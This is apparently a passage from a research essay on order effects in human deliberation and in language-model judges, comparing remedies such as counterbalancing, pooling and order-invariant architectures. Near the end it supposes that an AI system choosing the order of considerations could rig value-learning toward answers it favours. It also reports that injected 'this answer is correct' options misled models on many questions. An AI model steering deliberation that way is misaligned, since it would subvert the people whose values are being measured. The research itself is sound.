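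Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging over random orders helps in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. Decision models, such as JEV, return a probability for each option on a list without writing any text. The researchers trained one and tested it on seven sets of questions. On average it was right 67.9% of the time, but the share of questions it got right in every order tested was 10.4 percentage points lower. Averaging over two random orders reduced this gap to 7.0 points, four orders to 5.0 and eight to 3.5.

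A researcher can rotate a single list instead of drawing orders at random. The four rotations of ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each item appears once in every position, but A still comes before B in three of the four. If hearing A first changes how people understand B, averaging over rotations won't cancel the effect. This may be why ten rotations left a larger gap (8.7 points) than eight random orders (7.8 points) when Liu and colleagues tested questions with ten options. Adding the reverse of each rotation would put A before B in half the orders, and would require only 20 orders for ten considerations. Some pairs, such as A and C, would still never be adjacent.

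A pair of answers has only two possible orders, so two runs cover both. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight decision models as judges. All eight showed a position bias, even though the prompts told them to ignore the order of the answers. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities necessarily removed the bias, at twice the cost, and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Judges that write out their reasoning may need this correction less than they used to. Among five such judges from 2026, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than simply repeating the question did. For two older OpenAI models, the differences were 37 and 21.

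### Why counterbalancing protects averages but not individuals

Interviewing Ines again in the reverse order a few months later wouldn't recreate a first hearing, because she may remember her earlier answer or have changed her mind for other reasons. A restarted model doesn't have this problem, because it keeps nothing from its previous run.

Researchers therefore usually give each person one order and use each order equally often. Suppose they randomly assign 1,000 people from the first panel, 500 to each order. About 350 people in one half and 150 in the other will support the policy, for a total of about 500 out of 1,000. The average across people estimates the same $F$ that researchers would get if they could test everyone in both orders.

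Ines's record still contains her answer in only one order. At least 40% of this panel would have answered differently in the other order, and the data can't show whether she is one of them. If a company trained a personal assistant for each participant on that participant's answer, order effects would cancel out across all the assistants but remain in each order-sensitive person's assistant.

In group deliberation, each separate group counts as one run, whatever its size. A citizens' assembly whose members all hear the speakers together therefore experiences only one order. Its organizers could split it into parallel groups that hear the speakers in different orders, but each group would have to be large enough to deliberate well, and there would have to be enough groups to compare.

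### How pooling can turn order sensitivity into indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether language models have consistent preferences. They showed models two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, and told them to reply with one letter. They then swapped the two states, asked again and pooled the counts. If a model answers "A" every time, the researchers record a 50–50 preference, because each state gets half of the choices. They use these pooled preferences to fit a numerical value to each state.

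The researchers argue that models forced to choose between options they value equally express indifference by always picking A. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. The order therefore seems to have decided only the close choice, at $3,000. Pooling both orders also made the fitted values better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

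The car example is fairly convincing. The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence, because the fitted values cannot represent a preference for a letter. Removing that preference from the data should improve the fit whether or not the preference expresses indifference. A more direct test would add "equal" as a third answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* does this for LLM judges and counts answering "equal" in both orders separately from picking the same position twice. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should mostly switch to "equal".

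Requiring a one-letter answer may also create some of the order sensitivity. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs of answers for which a judge model did not begin its reply with a verdict unless forced to. Swapping the answers reversed 89.7% of the verdicts when the judge had to start with a letter, and 47.5% when it wrote its reply first. Some apparent indifference might therefore disappear if models could reason before choosing.

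Pooling is riskier when the items are arguments instead of options. The panel that gives 70% in one order and 30% in the other also ends up at 50–50, but calling its members indifferent would be a mistake, since they might hold firm views after either order. Developers can see this only if they keep the counts for each order as well as the pooled figure.

### Answering at the same time

A group can remove speaking order from its first round by having everyone write an answer before reading anyone else's. This keeps anyone from conforming to an earlier speaker in that round, as GPT-4.1 often did when Claude spoke first.

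If the process stops before members read one another's answers, the group hasn't deliberated. Once members read the answers, the order they read them in can influence them again. An organizer can give each member the answers in a different random order so that the same answer doesn't always come first, but each member can still be influenced by the order they happen to get.

Writing at the same time also prevents people from building on what others know. Suppose a nurse on a panel of twelve knows that the hospital already gives priority to patients who care for young children. If she speaks first, the others can discuss whether that rule is strong enough, but if everyone writes at once, the other eleven may argue about whether to introduce a rule that already exists. A second round can correct this, but it takes more time, and some people may defend what they have already written.

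### Scoring each consideration separately

A procedure can also give each consideration its own score and add the scores up:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = s(x_1) + s(x_2) + \dots + s(x_n).$$

Scoring each consideration on its own and adding the scores gives the same total in any order, and ten considerations need only ten scores. But the total misses any effect that depends on a combination of considerations. Suppose Ines hears that a patient has two young children, which adds 20 points to her support for giving that patient priority. She also hears that the children's grandparents adopted them years ago, which means little to her on its own and scores zero. Together, the two facts might add only 2 points to her support, but the procedure adds 20.

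Murphy and colleagues describe intermediate procedures that consider a few items at a time. With ten considerations, averaging over all ordered pairs takes 90 runs and would capture the link between the children and the adoption. Averaging over ordered triples takes 720. Murphy and colleagues prove that each increase in the number of items considered together lets the procedure represent patterns it couldn't before.

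With people, scoring each consideration separately doesn't automatically remove order effects, because someone scoring the second consideration still remembers the first. Researchers could give each consideration to a different group. They would then know how much each one moves people on average when they hear nothing else, but no participant would have judged the question as a whole.

When language models score options separately, the accuracy they lose depends on what information they are given. Liu and colleagues trained a version that processed each option without access to the question or the other options, and that then compared the results with the question. It averaged 60.5%, against 67.9% for the ordinary version. The drop was especially large on "which of these is NOT ..." questions, from 68.0% to 44.4%.

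In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a method that scores each option with the question in view but the other options hidden. On both models they tested, its accuracy was within one point of an ordinary model with the same training. The method suits questions where each option can be right or wrong on its own, and the researchers note that it fits "none of the above" less well. It would also fail to reproduce choices that depend on comparing the options, such as a polite guest taking the second-largest slice of cake.

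### Language models that cannot detect the order

A language model normally gets information about order from two sources. Each word or word fragment has a position number and can draw only on those before it. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both. It starts every item on a list from the same position number, so no item comes first, and it prevents the words in one item from drawing on the words in another. The words within an item keep their order.

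The barrier between items is necessary because the model can otherwise mix up items that share position numbers. For example, a list containing "Paris is great" and "London is awful" has the same words at the same position numbers as one containing "Paris is awful" and "London is great". Without the barrier, the model can't tell which adjective belongs to which city.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that Set-LLM's output is the same for every order of the list, and tested the method with five models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On difficult science questions, an ordinary version of the small model Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% across orders, but answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 57.8% in every order. When both versions had extra training, Set-LLM beat the ordinary models' average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons.

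Other researchers have found different drawbacks. An earlier method, described in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and Brown, 2024), needs no retraining, but Teng and colleagues found that it answered only about half of their questions correctly. They also rebuilt Set-LLM because its code was not public, and their version was 4.0 and 5.9 points less accurate than Prism-1 on the two models they tried. Liu and colleagues tested tree attention, in which each option can draw on the question but not on the other options, while the final step can draw on everything. It matched the ordinary model's 67.9% average with no variation between orders, but each training step took about 20% longer.

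A small amount of order dependence can remain because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Egressy and Stühmer avoided this by calculating with more digits. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fixing the order of the calculations also removed the remaining variation.

Simpler remedies have worked less well. Teng and colleagues trained models on shuffled lists, but after three rounds of training, one shuffle still changed about 6% of the answers. Liu and colleagues tried to estimate a model's average preference for each position and subtract it, but the gap between average and worst-case accuracy grew from 10.4 to 12.5 points. The increase came mostly from the three smallest sets of questions, probably because estimates from so few questions were noisy. Subtracting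 an average also can't remove order sensitivity that differs from question to question, and most order sensitivity seems to be of this kind.

Sorting the list alphabetically guarantees the same answer for every starting order, since the model always sees the same list. But when Teng and colleagues sorted from Z to A, 7.2% of the answers changed for one model and 8.5% for the other. Similarly, an interviewer who always starts with the children because "children" comes before "waiting list" in the alphabet has an order-invariant procedure, but that fixed order could still affect the answers.

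These tests used short options and questions with known answers, which limits what they can show about learning values. Egressy and Stühmer suggest that their method could also work for supporting documents, which would be closer to a set of arguments. Even then, it would remove only the effect of reading order. If one side wrote its argument after seeing the other's, speaking order has already affected the text.

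### Returning to early answers at the end

People can go back and revise their answers once they have heard everything. This helps when they answered early questions before they had relevant information, as did the people in the trolley experiments who rated Switch before reading Push. It also takes little extra effort and lets researchers compare each person's answers before and after the review.

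Ines also reviews the considerations in some order. Suppose she always moves halfway towards 100 when she considers the children and halfway towards 0 when she considers the waiting list. She starts at 50, hears both, and then reviews both once.

| First hearing | Before the review | After reviewing children, then list | After reviewing list, then children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, then list | 37.5 | 34.4 | 59.4 |
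| List, then children | 62.5 | 40.6 | 65.6 |

If everybody reviews the considerations in the same order, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 25 points to about 6. But the order of the review now makes a 25-point difference, as much as the order of the first hearing did before. An organizer who saw the groups converge might conclude that the order effect had disappeared, when the shared review had only moved everyone in the same direction. The final joint session in New Haven could have done the same.

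Ines could avoid the problem by weighing both considerations together instead of adjusting a running estimate. A one-page summary would make that easier for two considerations, but perhaps not for ten. A review would also help less if the first consideration had changed how she interpreted the second, because she might interpret it the same way again.

### Keeping only verdicts that survive reordering

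A more cautious rule is to accept a verdict only if it is the same in different orders. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five AI judges compare answers in both orders, kept the verdict if the two runs agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. On 400 comparisons from ordinary use, this raised all five judges' agreement with human judgments by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On about 200 comparisons where one answer was clearly better, it lowered all five judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because it replaced correct verdicts with ties.

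The rule can leave many questions undecided. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, ended up with ties in 32.8% of the ordinary comparisons. When Soumik also told it to reason step by step and score each answer on several criteria, its verdicts differed between orders less often, and the share of ties fell to 12.5%.

If a verdict is accepted only when it holds in every order checked, each additional order can reduce the number of accepted verdicts but not increase it. In tests by Teng and colleagues, an ordinary model trained on shuffled lists was right on 80.4% of questions in the original order, on 77.8% in both the original and a shuffled order, and on 74.9% in every rotation of the list. A developer has to decide how many orders are enough.

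For people, the rule applies at the level of groups. A developer could adopt a policy only if a majority supports it in each order. A policy with 60% support in one order and 55% in the other would pass, but one with 70% and 30% would not. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where there is too much spread. However, the existing policy stays in place whenever a proposed one fails in any order, so its supporters have a reason to look for an order in which the alternative loses.

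### Whether invariance is the right aim

A procedure that supports priority for parents whatever arguments are presented is perfectly order-invariant, but nobody would learn anything from running it. Tahmasebi and Weber mention such constant functions as the trivial case, which needs only one run. A developer who selects procedures only for stability may end up with one that barely responds to what people hear.

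Invariance to order is easiest to defend when order carries no meaning. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) gives the example of documents that a search system retrieves for a language model, which form an unordered set. Considerations in a deliberation, however, often depend on one another. People can make little sense of a reply before they hear the argument it answers, or of a figure for "life-years gained" before someone explains how doctors estimate it. Averaging over all orders therefore includes many that would only confuse people.

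One could average over only the sensible orders. Suppose there are four items: an explanation of how allocation works, an argument for parents, an argument for the waiting list, and a reply to the argument for parents. If the explanation has to come first and the reply has to come after the argument it answers, only 3 of the 24 orders remain. This is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't neutral. The argument for parents never comes last, so if people give more weight to what they hear last, the waiting list has an advantage in all three orders. Adding a response from the other side would reduce this advantage, although each order would still end with one side's case.

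A good teaching order might therefore produce better judgments than a random one, even though another order would have produced different judgments. Researchers could test part of this by giving some people the teaching order and others a shuffled one, then asking everyone factual questions about the material. If the teaching order improved understanding and moved opinions equally in both directions, there would be a good case for using it. If it improved understanding but moved most people towards the organizer's view, the result would be harder to interpret, because better-informed people might agree with the organizer more often.

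### Who gets to choose the order

The main objection to a teaching order is that whoever designs it gains power over the result. An economist may sincerely believe that people need to understand costs before they can discuss fairness, while a patients' group believes the reverse. Both can describe their preferred order as the natural way to learn the subject. If an AI system chooses the order and benefits from certain answers, the learning process may also become riggable, meaning that the system can steer it toward those answers.

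Publishing the order of considerations lets critics object to it and repeat the procedure with a different one, but it doesn't change the order's effect on the people who took part. It also reveals little about how the company chose the order if the company tried 20 in private and published only the one it liked best. To address this, the company would have to commit to an order before collecting any answers and disclose any pilot studies.

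Randomizing the order prevents the organizer from choosing it to get a particular result, as long as they can't repeat the draw. It can also give every side the same chance of a favourable order. But a single draw for a whole assembly can still produce a lopsided schedule, and it yields only one result. Separate draws for many people or groups are better, because researchers can average the results and see how much they vary. The organizer can restrict the draw to sensible orders, but choosing those orders gives them back some of the power that randomizing was supposed to remove.

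Letting participants choose the order gives them a part in forming their own values, which matters on the constructivist view. Ines might want to hear first from the side she is inclined to disagree with, but others may start with what they already believe and then stop paying attention. Participants also choose from a menu that has its own order and uses short descriptions written by someone else. If those who start with the children end up supporting parents more often, that may be because they already leaned that way, not because of the order. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask everyone which order they prefer and then give a random half the other one.

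Even when a procedure ignores order, whoever chooses the considerations can still influence the result. If seven of ten considerations favour parents, averaging over every permutation won't correct the imbalance. Teng and colleagues found an example of this with Set-LLM and its forerunner, neither of which responds to the order of the options. They added an option to each question containing a note that a particular wrong answer was correct. Set-LLM switched to that answer on 23% of the questions with one underlying model and 15% with the other, while the forerunner switched on 55% and 31%.
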